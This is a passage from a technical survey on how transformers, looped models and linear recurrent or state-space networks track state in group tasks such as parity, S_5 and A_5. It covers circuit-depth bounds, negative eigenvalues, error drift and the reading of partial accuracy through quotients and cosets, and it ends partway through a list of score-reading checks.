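At 256 moves, 16 times the training length, the three PAR runs scored 100%, 100% and 99%, and both A_5 runs stayed well above chance. The loop alone doesn't explain these results. When every iteration had to predict the final answer, accuracy fell halfway to chance at about twice the training length. It fell sooner when the model had intermediate targets but no rescaling.

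The method needs a suitable number of iterations. On a test with swaps, the model answered correctly after one iteration per swap, but a few extra iterations made the answer wrong. So Wang and colleagues trained it to signal when it was finished. After training on sequences of at most 32 swaps, this version placed all five items correctly in 92.9% of sequences of 512 swaps, averaged over six runs. The figure was 93.2% when the experimenters supplied the number of iterations.

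Intermediate targets are easy to generate for a synthetic task but rarely exist for real data. One version of the method avoids them by using the model's own answer on the first k moves as the target for iteration k, and it reached 85% at 256 moves. The loop didn't help the model decide whether one point in a graph can be reached from another, a task without a fixed sequence of intermediate states.

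### What written steps add

A written chain of thought also adds sequential steps, because each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. If the network writes one state per input, it gets as many passes as there are inputs, so a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. The chain also removes the sensitivity problem. Hahn and Rofin prove that each step has bounded sensitivity, and found that sharpness stayed low up to lengths of about 300.

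*Ceiling of a Task* examines when such a chain is necessary. It defines a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. A procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times is such a circuit, so it can't exceed the ceiling. The ceiling is 1 for solvable groups. Assuming as before that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, it is 1/60 for A_5 on long inputs.

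Filler tokens can't replace a chain on A_5, because they make the input longer without making any pass depend on an earlier one. A fixed number of hidden "thinking" steps can't replace it either. A fixed-depth circuit also can't convincingly imitate a working chain. If a model solves A_5 perfectly, the imitation's distribution over chains must differ from the real one by at least 59/60, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. All the sequential work has to happen in the chain, because reading the answer from it takes only one pass.

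In the experiments, four-layer transformers trained with a chain solved A_5 perfectly at every length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. This shows that the trained models relied on their chains. It does not show that a chain was necessary, because the same replacement also reduced accuracy to chance on groups that a single pass can solve.

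The test is more informative for transformers trained without a chain of thought. These models were trained with a label at every position, and *Ceiling of a Task* measured how far into a sequence of elements from A_5 they could still give the correct running product.

| Layers | Positions tracked | Positions covered by composing in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 16 |
| 8 | about 110 | 256 |

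For the two- and four-layer networks, the number of positions stopped growing as the sequences got longer, as expected if depth limits them. These networks did better than composing elements in pairs would allow, which is possible because a layer with several heads can combine more than two elements. The eight-layer network did worse, so its limit probably came from training rather than depth.

A chain removes the depth limit but doesn't guarantee length generalization. In the swap test of Wang and colleagues, a model that wrote out every state was perfect at 32 swaps, the longest training length. It got 36% of sequences right at 64 swaps and 0.8% at 256, which is the chance level of 1/120. With written states, the transformers of Liu and colleagues stayed perfect on parity up to length 128. Their format placed each state directly after its input, and their attention favoured recent positions.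 Without this recency bias, the written states didn't improve length generalization. A model that writes its chain after the whole input also has to find the next move in that input at each step, which may be what fails on longer sequences.

### Telling the causes apart

The natural control for a depth limit is the comparison described earlier with solvable groups of the same size, using the same lengths and labels. Without a chain, the four-layer networks in *Ceiling of a Task* solved C_60 at length 128 but scored only 1/4 on A_4 × C_5, although its ceiling is also 1. A network scores 1/4 if it computes only the commutative part of the answer and guesses among the four remaining elements. The paper attributes this to training, which didn't find the rest of the solution. Since training can miss solutions that exist, failure on A_5 under the same conditions is weak evidence of a depth limit.

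The same control also applies to the paper's results for Qwen3, a family of open language models. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on products of four elements of A_5 with its full chain of thought, while no model in the family scored above 3% without one. But the models did equally badly without a chain of thought on C_60 and A_4 × C_5, and four elements need only two rounds of pairwise multiplication. A lack of depth therefore can't explain these failures. The models more likely never learned to apply such a multiplication table within a single pass.

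Adding layers is a less decisive way to test whether depth is the problem, because it can also make training easier. Liu and colleagues' best accuracy on S_5 rose from 33% with seven layers to 99% with thirteen, although seven were probably enough to represent a solution. If more layers don't help at all, depth is unlikely to be the main problem.

If a transformer fails because of its training, changing the labels, starting weights or random seed should affect the result even when the architecture stays the same. For parity, the simplest test is to replace the final label with running labels. An experimenter can also load a hand-built solution, as Chiang and Cholak did, to confirm that the architecture can run it. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, average accuracy at 256 moves was between 58% and 81%, but the best run at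 each size scored 100%, so the weaker runs failed because of training.

A length-specific solution works on new sequences of the training lengths but fails on longer ones, even when the network has enough layers to handle them. The 24-layer model in the PAR comparison could solve 16 moves in one pass but scored at chance on 32, even though composing twice as many moves in pairs takes only one more round. Increasing the depth to 48 layers raised the score on 32 moves to only 39%.

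Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether having such a solution hinders learning a general one, by training their looped model on A_5 from two starting points. Both runs that started from the original language model worked at 16 times the training length. When training started from a model that already solved up to 16 moves in a single pass, accuracy fell halfway to chance at about 1.4 times the training length. That model kept its one-pass solution and never learned to advance one move per iteration.

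## What the test shows about recurrent and state-space models

Nonlinear recurrent networks pass most of these tests, but linear ones, which include state-space models such as Mamba, often fail even parity. This is surprising because both kinds pass a state from each position to the next, so one might expect state tracking to be the task they do best.

### Parity with a single number

Let the hidden state be one number with the update

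h_t = a(x_t) h_{t−1}, starting from h_0 = 1.

Setting a(0) = 1 and a(1) = −1 solves parity. Each 1 flips the sign of h and each 0 leaves it unchanged, so the input 1011 gives the states −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final minus sign means "odd". The state takes only two values, so the solution works at any length.

Now suppose that a = a(1) lies between 0 and 1. On an input of all 1s, the state is a^t, which shrinks toward 0. With a = 0.9, it is 0.0000266 after 100 ones and 0.0000239 after 101. A readout with fixed precision eventually can't distinguish consecutive states, although they correspond to opposite parities. Adding a constant at each step doesn't help, because the state still converges. For example, h_t = 0.9h_{t−1} + 1 approaches 10. With a = 1, adding the constant makes the state a count of the 1s, but the count needs about log₂ t bits, which eventually exceeds any fixed precision,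 and the readout still has to compute the remainder modulo 2.

In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved that this failure extends to networks with many layers and many hidden numbers. If the multipliers, or gates, are never negative, no such network can recognize parity at every length with finite precision. The theorem covers Mamba, whose gates are exponentials and therefore positive. S4 avoids the sign restriction but uses the same multipliers for every input, so a multiplier of −1 would flip the state on 0s as well as 1s. Sarrof and colleagues proved that these networks also fail, under a mild condition on their complex multipliers.

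Gates between 0 and 1 are well suited to memory. A gate of 1 holds a value, and a gate of 0 erases it so that the input can write a new one. Among the regular languages (the yes-or-no questions that a finite automaton can answer), networks with non-negative gates and finite precision recognize exactly the aperiodic ones. They can therefore run a memory cell for any length of time, which is hard for transformers, but they can't count modulo 2 or any larger number.

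### Why order needs more than a diagonal matrix

Mamba's gates form a diagonal matrix, with one gate for each number in the hidden state. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, but the order of cup swaps matters. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB.

Each input can add a vector to the state as well as multiply it, but this doesn't solve the problem if the network represents each order of the cups by one hidden vector. Each input then rearranges the same six vectors, so their average stays the same. If we measure the hidden state relative to that average, the added vector drops out of the update, leaving only the diagonal matrix. Terzić and colleagues concluded more generally that, under an assumption about how hidden vectors represent states, one layer of an input-dependent diagonal model can only follow automata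 whose inputs commute.

Adding a second layer is enough for S_3, using the two rounds of counting described earlier. In the network Chung and colleagues write out, the first layer holds +1 or −1 for the parity of the swaps. The second layer holds a complex number. Each rotation of the cups turns that number by 120°, in a direction that depends on the first layer.

The second layer needs complex numbers because the task requires a cycle of three, and repeated multiplication by a real number can only make a value grow, shrink, stay the same or alternate between two values. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved a general version of this result for linear recurrent networks with any number of layers. They showed that counting modulo m in finite precision requires update matrices whose products have a non-real eigenvalue,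 unless m is a power of two. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix multiplies some vector without otherwise changing it. Powers of two are an exception because layers of sign flips can count in binary.

### The circuit bound and the depth experiment

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues proved a different limit for networks with more precise numbers, using about log n bits each for an input of length n, which is enough to count the 1s. In S4, each earlier input contributes to the current state through a power of one fixed matrix, and TC⁰ circuits can compute such powers and add up the contributions. In Mamba, the matrices vary but are diagonal, so each entry of their product is an ordinary product of numbers, which TC⁰ circuits can also compute. A network with a fixed number of layers of either kind is therefore in TC⁰ and cannot solve S_5 unless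 TC⁰ equals NC¹.

The proof doesn't extend to dense matrices that depend on the input. If each input multiplies the state by its own permutation matrix, one layer solves S_5, because the running product of the matrices is the answer. Merrill and colleagues proposed this repair and one other, which applies a nonlinear function to the state after every update and so turns the model into an ordinary recurrent network.

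Their experiment used A_5 rather than S_5, with C_60 and A_4 × C_5 as controls of the same size. At each of several sequence lengths, they trained networks to predict the running product at every position and recorded the fewest layers needed to get more than 90% of new sequences entirely right. On A_5, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences grew. A nonlinear recurrent network and a version of S4 with input-dependent dense matrices needed only one layer at every length.

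The required depth also grew on A_4 × C_5, which is solvable, so the TC⁰ bound can't explain the whole pattern. For Mamba, part of the growth may come from its positive gates, which Sarrof and colleagues showed rule out modular counting at fixed precision in any group. The growth on A_5 is consistent with the TC⁰ bound but isn't strong evidence that the bound caused it.

Terzić and colleagues tested a dense model on longer sequences. The model learns a small dictionary of matrices, mixes them according to the input, and rescales the columns of the result to keep the state from growing. They trained one-layer networks on sequences of up to 40 inputs and tested them on lengths from 1 to 500. D_4 is the group of eight symmetries of a square, in which the order of combining symmetries matters. The scores are the best of three runs, averaged over the test lengths.

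| One-layer network | Parity | D_4 | A_5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 50.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Complex diagonal matrices | 99.3% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Dense input-dependent matrices | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guessing | 50% | 12.5% | 1.7% |

When each training sequence started from a random state, the dense model trained on A_5 sequences of length up to eight and reached 100% accuracy on lengths of up to 500. On a modular arithmetic task, replacing the linear readout with a small nonlinear network lowered the best score from 99.9% to 71.9%.

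### Swaps as reflections

Dense matrices require a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for matrices that require less but can still express permutations. One starting point is DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network that stores associations in a matrix. For each input it computes a vector k of length 1 and a number β, then multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This leaves the part of the state perpendicular to k unchanged and multiplies the part along k by 1 − β. In the original model β lies between 0 and 1, so an update can preserve the part along k, shrink it or erase it.

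Grazzi and colleagues let β go up to 2. At β = 2 the update reverses the part along k, which makes it a reflection. To swap the cups in positions 1 and 2, take k = (1, −1, 0)/√2. The matrix kkᵀ has the rows (1/2, −1/2, 0), (−1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so I − 2kkᵀ has the rows

(0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1).

If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for cups A, B and C, this matrix turns (1, 2, 3) into (2, 1, 3), or BAC. With β = 1, the result would be (1.5, 1.5, 3), and the first two cups would be indistinguishable.

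One reflection can't produce a 3-cycle, because repeating a reflection undoes it, while a 3-cycle takes three repetitions to return to the start. Two reflections can. The second one uses k = (0, 1, −1)/√2, which swaps positions 2 and 3 and turns (2, 1, 3) into (2, 3, 1), or BCA. The product of the two matrices, with the first on the right, has the rows

(0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0).

Applying the cyclic shift three times takes (1, 2, 3) to (2, 3, 1), then to (3, 1, 2), and back to (1, 2, 3). The two mirrors meet at 60°, so reflecting the state in one and then the other rotates it by twice that angle, 120°.

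A permutation that moves m objects takes at most m − 1 reflections, so S_5 needs up to four. Grazzi and colleagues proved that one layer can track any finite group if its update for each input can combine enough reflections. *DeltaProduct* (2025) does this by making several DeltaNet updates for each input. With one update it is the original DeltaNet, and as updates are added its transition matrix approaches a dense one, but they require more computation.

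For Mamba, Grazzi and colleagues replaced each gate s with 2s − 1, so that it ranges from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Neither change adds computation or lets the state grow through repeated multiplication. They trained the models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. Each score in the table is the best of three runs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The arithmetic task is to evaluate sums without brackets, modulo a fixed number.

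| Model | Range of multipliers | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Both models solved parity with negative multipliers. Only DeltaNet came close to solving arithmetic, as expected if arithmetic needs rotations, which real diagonal matrices can't produce.

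The results on S_5 depended on how many reflections each input required. Grazzi and colleagues trained on sequences of 32 permutations and counted a sequence as correct only if every running product was right. When the inputs were swaps or "do nothing", a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the original range generalized only slightly beyond the training length. Adding permutations of three objects made every model worse, although five layers with the wider range still generalized well. With all 120 permutations as inputs, every model's score fell to zero before length 30, within the training length.

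They then spread each permutation over four tokens, which gave the network four updates to apply it. The five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range now stayed accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. Mamba did poorly on all four versions, with or without negative gates.

### What rounding changes

According to a theorem by Grazzi and colleagues, a linear recurrent network with finite precision can solve parity only if its update matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. In 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gave a counterexample for networks that round during the update. It uses Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet with a gate that can shrink the whole state, and keeps all eigenvalues between 0 and 1.

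The example rounds every product to two decimal places. With k = (−0.8, 0.6) and β = 1, the update matrix has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Starting from the state (0.12, 0.15), one update gives

0.36 × 0.12 + 0.48 × 0.15 → 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11

0.48 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.15 → 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16.

Another update takes (0.11, 0.16) back to (0.12, 0.15):

0.36 × 0.11 + 0.48 × 0.16 → 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12

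0.48 × 0.11 + 0.64 × 0.16 → 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

The network alternates between these two states throughout the input, so its state indicates whether it has read an even or odd number of symbols. To compute ordinary parity, it can set β = 0 for every input 0, which leaves the state unchanged. In exact arithmetic, the first update would give (0.1152, 0.1536), and later updates would not change that vector.

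The earlier theorem still holds under its assumption that the network multiplies exactly, but the counterexample allows rounding. The hierarchy paper investigated this case because Gated DeltaNets without negative eigenvalues had unexpectedly succeeded on the solvable tasks in its benchmark, StateBench. But the two states in the counterexample differ by the smallest step that the number format allows, and the construction works only with a suitable rounding rule. It proves that such a network exists but does not show that trained networks track parity this way.

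The paper also reports periodic behaviour without rounding in more general linear networks. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but alternating between them returns every vector to its start after six rounds. If the inputs a and b apply these two matrices, a network that reads a and b in turn can therefore count the pairs exactly, modulo six. This doesn't contradict the proof by Grazzi and colleagues, which concerns a single repeated input. DeltaNet with β of at most 1 can't produce such a cycle, because in exact arithmetic any eigenvalue of a product of its updates is either 1 or smaller than 1 in size, so the cycle would fade away.

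### Why a correct solution can drift

Even a network that can represent a group exactly learns only an approximation, and small errors may build up as it runs. Chung and colleagues showed that a linear recurrent network can't remove these errors.

Take an input sequence that restores every state, such as the same swap twice. An exact tracker must return the hidden vector c of each state to itself. In a linear network, the combined update has the form F(h) = Ah + b, so for any two states

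c − c′ = F(c) − F(c′) = A(c − c′).

The matrix A therefore leaves the difference between any two states unchanged. An error that pushes the hidden vector from one state toward another lies along the difference between them, so A does not shrink it either. The network could shrink such errors only by also moving the states closer together.

Suppose a network represents C_6 as six points on a circle, 60° apart, and each input turns the state 0.1° too far. After 300 inputs the state is 30° off, halfway to the next point. Parity needs only two points, 180° apart, so the same error per input would take 900 inputs to move the state halfway. In general, if each step adds an error of size d in a constant direction and the closest states are a distance M apart, the network has about M/(2d) steps before it confuses them.

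Nonlinear networks can correct errors in their state because their update can act differently in different parts of the state space. For example, a hidden unit that updates by h → tanh(2h) when the state should stay the same has two stable values, about 0.96 and −0.96. If noise moves it from 0.96 to 0.70, the next three updates bring it to 0.885, 0.944 and 0.955. The same rule pulls negative values toward −0.96, so it removes errors without merging the two states.

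Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 uniformly random group elements and tested them on lengths up to 1,000. The table gives the longest length at which the best of 81 runs had at least 90% accuracy, first for one layer and then for two. A score of 60 means the network learned the task but did not reach 90% accuracy at any longer length tested. Mamba-3 is a newer version of Mamba with complex multipliers, and AUSSM is a diagonal model whose complex multipliers all have magnitude 1. The two delta-rule models allow negative eigenvalues.

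| Network | Parity | C_6 | S_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | failed / 60 | failed / 60 | failed / failed |
| Mamba with negative gates | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | failed / 60 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 / failed | 200 / 100 | failed / failed |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | failed / 100 | failed / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
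| Dense linear network with input gates | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Nonlinear (tanh) network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Some of these results fit the theory of what each network can represent. With one layer, Gated DeltaNet has a single reflection per input and fails on C_6 and S_3, which need rotations, while Gated DeltaProduct learns both. But what a network can represent doesn't reliably predict the sequence lengths it can handle. AUSSM can represent C_6 exactly, yet passed only up to length 200. Mamba with negative gates can't count modulo 3 at every length, but with two layers it did equally well on C_6, so it must have found a solution that works only up to a limited length.

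Parity is a weak test of error correction. A linear network can flip between two states by reflecting the hidden vector about their midpoint, which reverses the direction of any error at each flip but doesn't shrink it. The answer stays correct as long as the error is smaller than the wide margin between the states. A perfect score at length 1,000 therefore doesn't show that the network can correct errors. The groups C_6 and S_3 are better tests of that ability.

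To observe the correction directly, Chung and colleagues added a little noise to the hidden state at step 20 of an S_3 sequence and compared the result with an undisturbed run. In the tanh network, the difference shrank to about five millionths of its original size by step 1,000. In Gated DeltaProduct, it fell only to 0.44 of its original size. In the one-layer dense network with input gates, it grew by a factor of 4 × 10^11 by step 500. That network still passed the test at that length because the distances between its states had also grown, and only the ratio of the error to those distances affects whether it passes.

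That ratio predicted when networks would fail. For each linear network that had learned S_3, Chung and colleagues found the step at which the average error reached half the distance between the two closest states. This step correlated strongly with the longest length the network passed (r = 0.87 on logarithmic scales). The networks failed somewhat later than this step, when the error was about as large as the full distance.

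Drift does not set a fixed limit on the length a model can track. The dense model of Terzić and colleagues is also linear, yet it still tracked A_5 at length 500. Its dictionary may let it learn matrices so close to exact permutations that the errors stay small over many steps. Results also vary between training runs. The two-layer dense network with input gates reached length 1,000 on S_3 in its best run, but averaged 467 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 462. The tanh network reached 1,000 with every seed.

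Tests on short sequences can hide drift. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies*, Li and Lu (2026) train a network that stores its state as angles to count modulo 3 on sequences of length 16, and report nearly 100% accuracy at length 64. But they also group it with Mamba and the transformer as models whose accuracy falls as sequences get longer.

Only some nonlinearities supply the correction. Chung and colleagues trained one-layer networks on S_3 that differed only in the function applied after each update. Networks using tanh, ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), a maximum or minimum, or sorting of pairs of numbers all reached length 1,000. Networks that used layer normalisation or rescaled the whole vector to unit length failed to learn the task. These two operations rescale nearly all directions by the same factor, so they can't shrink an error without also shrinking the differences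 between states.

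## How to read partial accuracy

On S_4, where the state is one of the 24 orders of four cups, a random guess is right 1 time in 24. A network that scores 1/12 or 1/4 is often tracking a coarser state. On nearly every sequence, it narrows the 24 orders down to 12 or 4, then picks one of those at random.

### Quotients and cosets on S_4

Suppose the cups start in the order ABCD. A network that tracks only whether the current order is even or odd narrows it to 12 candidates, so picking one at random is right 1/12 of the time. The S_3 quotient, which appeared earlier as a step in solving S_4, narrows it further. It divides the 24 orders into six classes of four, with two orders in the same class if one of the double swaps (12)(34), (13)(24) or (14)(23) turns one into the other. ABCD shares a class with BADC, CDAB and DCBA. Any input sends all four members of a class to the same new class. For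 example, (12) turns these four orders into BACD, ABDC, DCAB and CDBA. A network that tracks only the class and picks one of its four members at random is right 1/4 of the time.

A network could also track the position of cup A alone, which leaves six possible orders for the other cups. The six states that share a position for A form a coset. If H is a subgroup, meaning a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same operation, then the right coset of a state q is Hq, the set of all products hq with h in H. Here H consists of the six permutations that fix position 1, where A starts. Applying one of them before q can change where the other three cups end up, but not where A does.

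Every quotient class is a coset, but the cosets of a subgroup form a quotient only if the classes of two consecutive stretches of input determine the class of the whole. Algebraists call a subgroup with this property normal. The cosets for A's position don't combine this way. If the first stretch moves A from position 1 to position 3, we need to know where the second stretch sends the cup in position 3, but its class only records where it sends the cup in position 1. We can still update A's position one input at a time, because we know where each input sends every cup.

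| What the network tracks | Classes | Orders per class | Expected accuracy | Quotient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 24 | 4.2% | Yes |
| Even or odd | 2 | 12 | 8.3% | Yes |
| Position of one cup | 4 | 6 | 16.7% | No |
| S_3 quotient | 6 | 4 | 25% | Yes |
| Full order | 24 | 1 | 100% | Yes |

### What transformers settle on

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, from September 2026, measured which of these coarser states networks learn. Its main experiments used four-layer transformers trained on sequences of 100 uniformly random group elements, with a label at every position. The groups included every non-commutative group with at most 12 elements, several larger ones with up to 125, and C_8 as a commutative control.

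The transformers got the first few positions right, and then their accuracy dropped to a level that depended on the group. The study explains this level by the group's abelianization, its largest commutative quotient. Two elements are in the same class of the abelianization if they differ by a product of commutators. If each class has f members, a network that tracks only the class should be right 1/f of the time.

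The table gives each group's range of accuracy across training runs, with each run's accuracy averaged over positions 17 to 100. D_5 is the group of symmetries of a pentagon, and SL(2,3) is a group of 2×2 matrices modulo 3. The training runs for D_4, A_4 and SL(2,3) were twice as long as the others.

| Group | Elements | Class size f | 1/f | Class correct | Element correct when class is correct |
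|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_4 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 99.94–99.99% | 49.95–50.05% |
| S_3 | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 99.89–99.92% | 33.32–33.39% |
| A_4 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 99.97% | 25.00–25.02% |
| D_5 | 10 | 5 | 20% | 89.34–99.99% | 19.99–20.07% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 99.95–99.98% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S_4 | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 99.77–99.98% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S_5 | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 79.36–99.99% | 1.65–1.66% |

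A_4 and SL(2,3) both have C_3 as their abelianization, but accuracies on them differ by a factor of two because their classes differ in size. On C_8, where every class has one member, a network with the same architecture and the standard amount of training reached 99.26%.

The study examined in detail one A_4 network, which also had standard training. The network identified the correct class 99.96% of the time but the correct element only 24.98% of the time. Its probabilities for the four members of the correct class were almost equal, differing from a uniform distribution by an average of 0.0002 bits. Certainty about one member would give a difference of 2 bits. The network was therefore uncertain which member was correct on each sequence, rather than confident and right on a quarter of them.

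These measurements are based on classes taken from the abelianization, so the study also looked for classes without specifying any in advance. For each of 41 transformers, across nine groups, it put states with similar average predictions into the same class. The resulting classes were exactly those of the abelianization for 38 transformers, and for the other three every state was in its own class.

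Longer training mostly extended the stretch of correct answers at the start of the sequence. After five million updates, a transformer trained on S_4 was accurate only up to position 9. Beyond position 16 it got parity right 99.67% of the time, but when parity was right it gave the correct element 8.28% of the time, close to the 1/12 expected from guessing among the 12 elements with that parity.

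The plateau may occur because the training signal cancels out. Sequences with the same class but different products push the weights in different directions. In nine transformers, the sum of these pushes at position 40 was only 0.8–3.3% of their individual sizes added together. Altering the gradients during training didn't extend the accurate stretch, so whether cancellation causes the plateau remains open.

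### The best accuracy without input order

The abelianization is also the most a network can work out about the product from the number of times each element occurs. These counts determine the product's class in the abelianization because they determine the product in any commutative group. They can't give a finer result that is correct for every sequence of three or more inputs, because the sequences x, y, z and x, z, y have the same counts but their products can differ by any commutator.

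Counts can still make some members of a class more likely than others. If every input is the identity, for example, the product is certain. Let C_t be the best accuracy that any predictor can reach from the counts of t inputs. For uniform inputs from a finite group, the study proves that C_t never rises with t and that

0 ≤ C_t − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) · √((t + 3) / 2^{t+1}).

The upper bound shrinks exponentially, so C_t approaches 1/f. The study's calculations show how much an order-blind predictor can gain on short sequences.

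| Sequence length | 3 | 4 | 8 | 17 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_3 | 63.4% | 54.6% | 38.5% | 33.5% | 33.3% |
| S_4 | 40.8% | 29.0% | 11.6% | 8.4% | 8.3% |

On S_4 sequences of length 4, a predictor that ignores input order can score higher than one that computes the S_3 quotient correctly and guesses among the four remaining permutations.

The study tested whether the transformers used order by shuffling the inputs before each position and comparing the predicted probabilities with those for the original order. In 28 networks on seven groups, the two distributions differed by only 0.001 to 0.016 bits at positions beyond the accurate stretch, on a scale where 1 bit means no overlap. The networks behaved much like predictors that only count how often each input occurs, though they may not have ignored order completely.

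Knowing parity doubles the chance of guessing correctly on S_5, from 0.83% to 1.67%. On A_5, counting the inputs doesn't help on long sequences, because the group's abelianization is trivial. The A_5 transformers scored 1.65–1.68%, which is chance. The S_5 networks with reliable parity scored about the same, but this is about twice chance for S_5, so raw accuracy is misleading unless it is compared with chance for the group.

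Transformers sometimes learn a finer quotient than parity. In a separate experiment with a different transformer, one network running on S_4 tracked the S_3 quotient, which, unlike parity, depends on the order of the inputs. The inputs were all odd permutations, so parity followed from the sequence length alone. Over positions 17 to 100, the network identified the correct class 89.3% of the time, and when it did, it identified the correct element 25.01% of the time. Five of the experiment's 21 runs, which covered seven groups, showed intermediate quotients of this kind.

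### Two mechanisms in transformers

Tracking parity can also be a step toward a full solution. Li and colleagues trained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a million sequences of 100 permutations from S_3 or S_5, with a label at every position. The models that learned the task used one of two mechanisms. In the associative mechanism, successive layers combine increasingly long stretches of input, as in the pairwise scheme described earlier. In the parity-associative mechanism, early layers compute the parity of the product, and the model finds the rest of the answer by combining stretches.

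The first evidence came from linear classifiers, or probes, trained to predict the state or its parity from each layer. With both mechanisms, the share of states the probe predicted correctly grew roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, the probe could predict parity from an early layer. By about the second layer of an S_3 model, a probe gave the correct state a probability of 1/3, as expected if only parity could be read from that layer. In associative models, the probe could predict parity only from the last layer or not at all.

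A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses it. They changed the first permutation in a sequence and ran the model on the changed version. At one layer, they replaced the internal vectors from the first position up to some position t with those from the original run. If this restores the original answer, the replaced vectors still carried information that the model needed.

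In associative models, longer and longer prefixes stopped affecting the answer at deeper layers, because their information had already moved to later positions. Parity-associative models showed the same pattern when the change to the input preserved the final parity. When the change reversed the parity, replacing a prefix after the early layers could restore other parts of the answer but not its parity, because the parity information had already reached the final position.

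Attention patterns supported the distinction between the parity-associative and associative mechanisms. In an S_3 model with the parity-associative mechanism, one attention head gave significantly more weight to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the lengths tested. In an associative S_3 model, no head did so at more than 3% of lengths.

The two mechanisms also differ on long sequences. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to some length, then became much less accurate. In associative models, accuracy on the state and on its parity fell below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate for longer, so at some lengths the model could still rule out half the candidate states. Associative models tended to generalize better and converge faster.

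The difference appears early in training. Parity-associative models first learned parity across all 100 positions and then the full state, while associative models learned both together. The order of the training data alone could determine which mechanism a model learned. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. Pythia models tended to become associative when pretrained and parity-associative when trained from scratch. Training on parity first made even the pretrained Pythia models parity-associative.

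### Non-normal cosets in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one input at a time, so it can track any right coset. The coset study trained two-layer LSTMs and GRUs with about as many parameters as its transformers. The accuracy of one LSTM on S_5 levelled off near 1/24, then 1/6, then 1/2, before the network solved the task. These levels correspond to subgroups that fix one, two and three objects. The network learned to follow one cup, then two, then three, before it could tell the last two apart.

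A_5 has no quotients other than the trivial group and itself, yet all three LSTMs and three GRUs in the main comparison passed through a stage with accuracy near 1/3. They were tracking the positions of two of the five objects, which leaves three possible even permutations. All six then reached about 99% accuracy or more, although one later lost that accuracy. With a higher learning rate, the GRUs never reached the 1/3 stage and still scored below 4% after 40,000 updates.

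The pattern of errors identified the subgroup H. If the true state is q and the network answers p, then pq⁻¹ belongs to H whenever p is in the right coset Hq. During the A_5 stages, about 97% of wrong answers met this condition. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 59 elements, only 2 in 59, or 3.4%, would meet it.

The study also found where these networks stored the coset. In four of the six networks, the average hidden vectors for the 20 cosets differed mainly along three directions and lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. This shape fits the group because A_5 is the group of rotations of a dodecahedron. In all six networks, replacing three or seven components of the hidden state with those from another sequence made 90.0–99.9% of the next 50 predictions follow the other sequence's coset.

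None of the standard transformers surveyed passed through a coset of a non-normal subgroup. This fits the idea that they combine stretches of input, which requires a quotient, but it doesn't prove that they can't learn other cosets. A modified transformer that fed its output at each position into the next position did pass through such a coset on S_4, in two runs from the same starting weights.

The input encoding can also affect the stages. In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), networks tended to learn components of similar strength in the encoding at the same time, while widely spaced strengths produced distinct plateaus. But strength isn't the only factor. In the coset study, the C_3 part and the non-commutative part of S_3 × C_3 had equal strength, yet the transformers learned only the C_3 part and the parity of the S_3 part.

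### A procedure for reading a score

Five checks separate most of these cases.

1. Plot accuracy by position. A network that is perfect on the first 18 of 100 positions of S_4 and then knows only parity averages 24.8%, almost the same as one that tracks the S_3 quotient throughout. Measure the plateau well after the accurate stretch ends. In one long D_4 run, accuracy took about 30 positions to settle.
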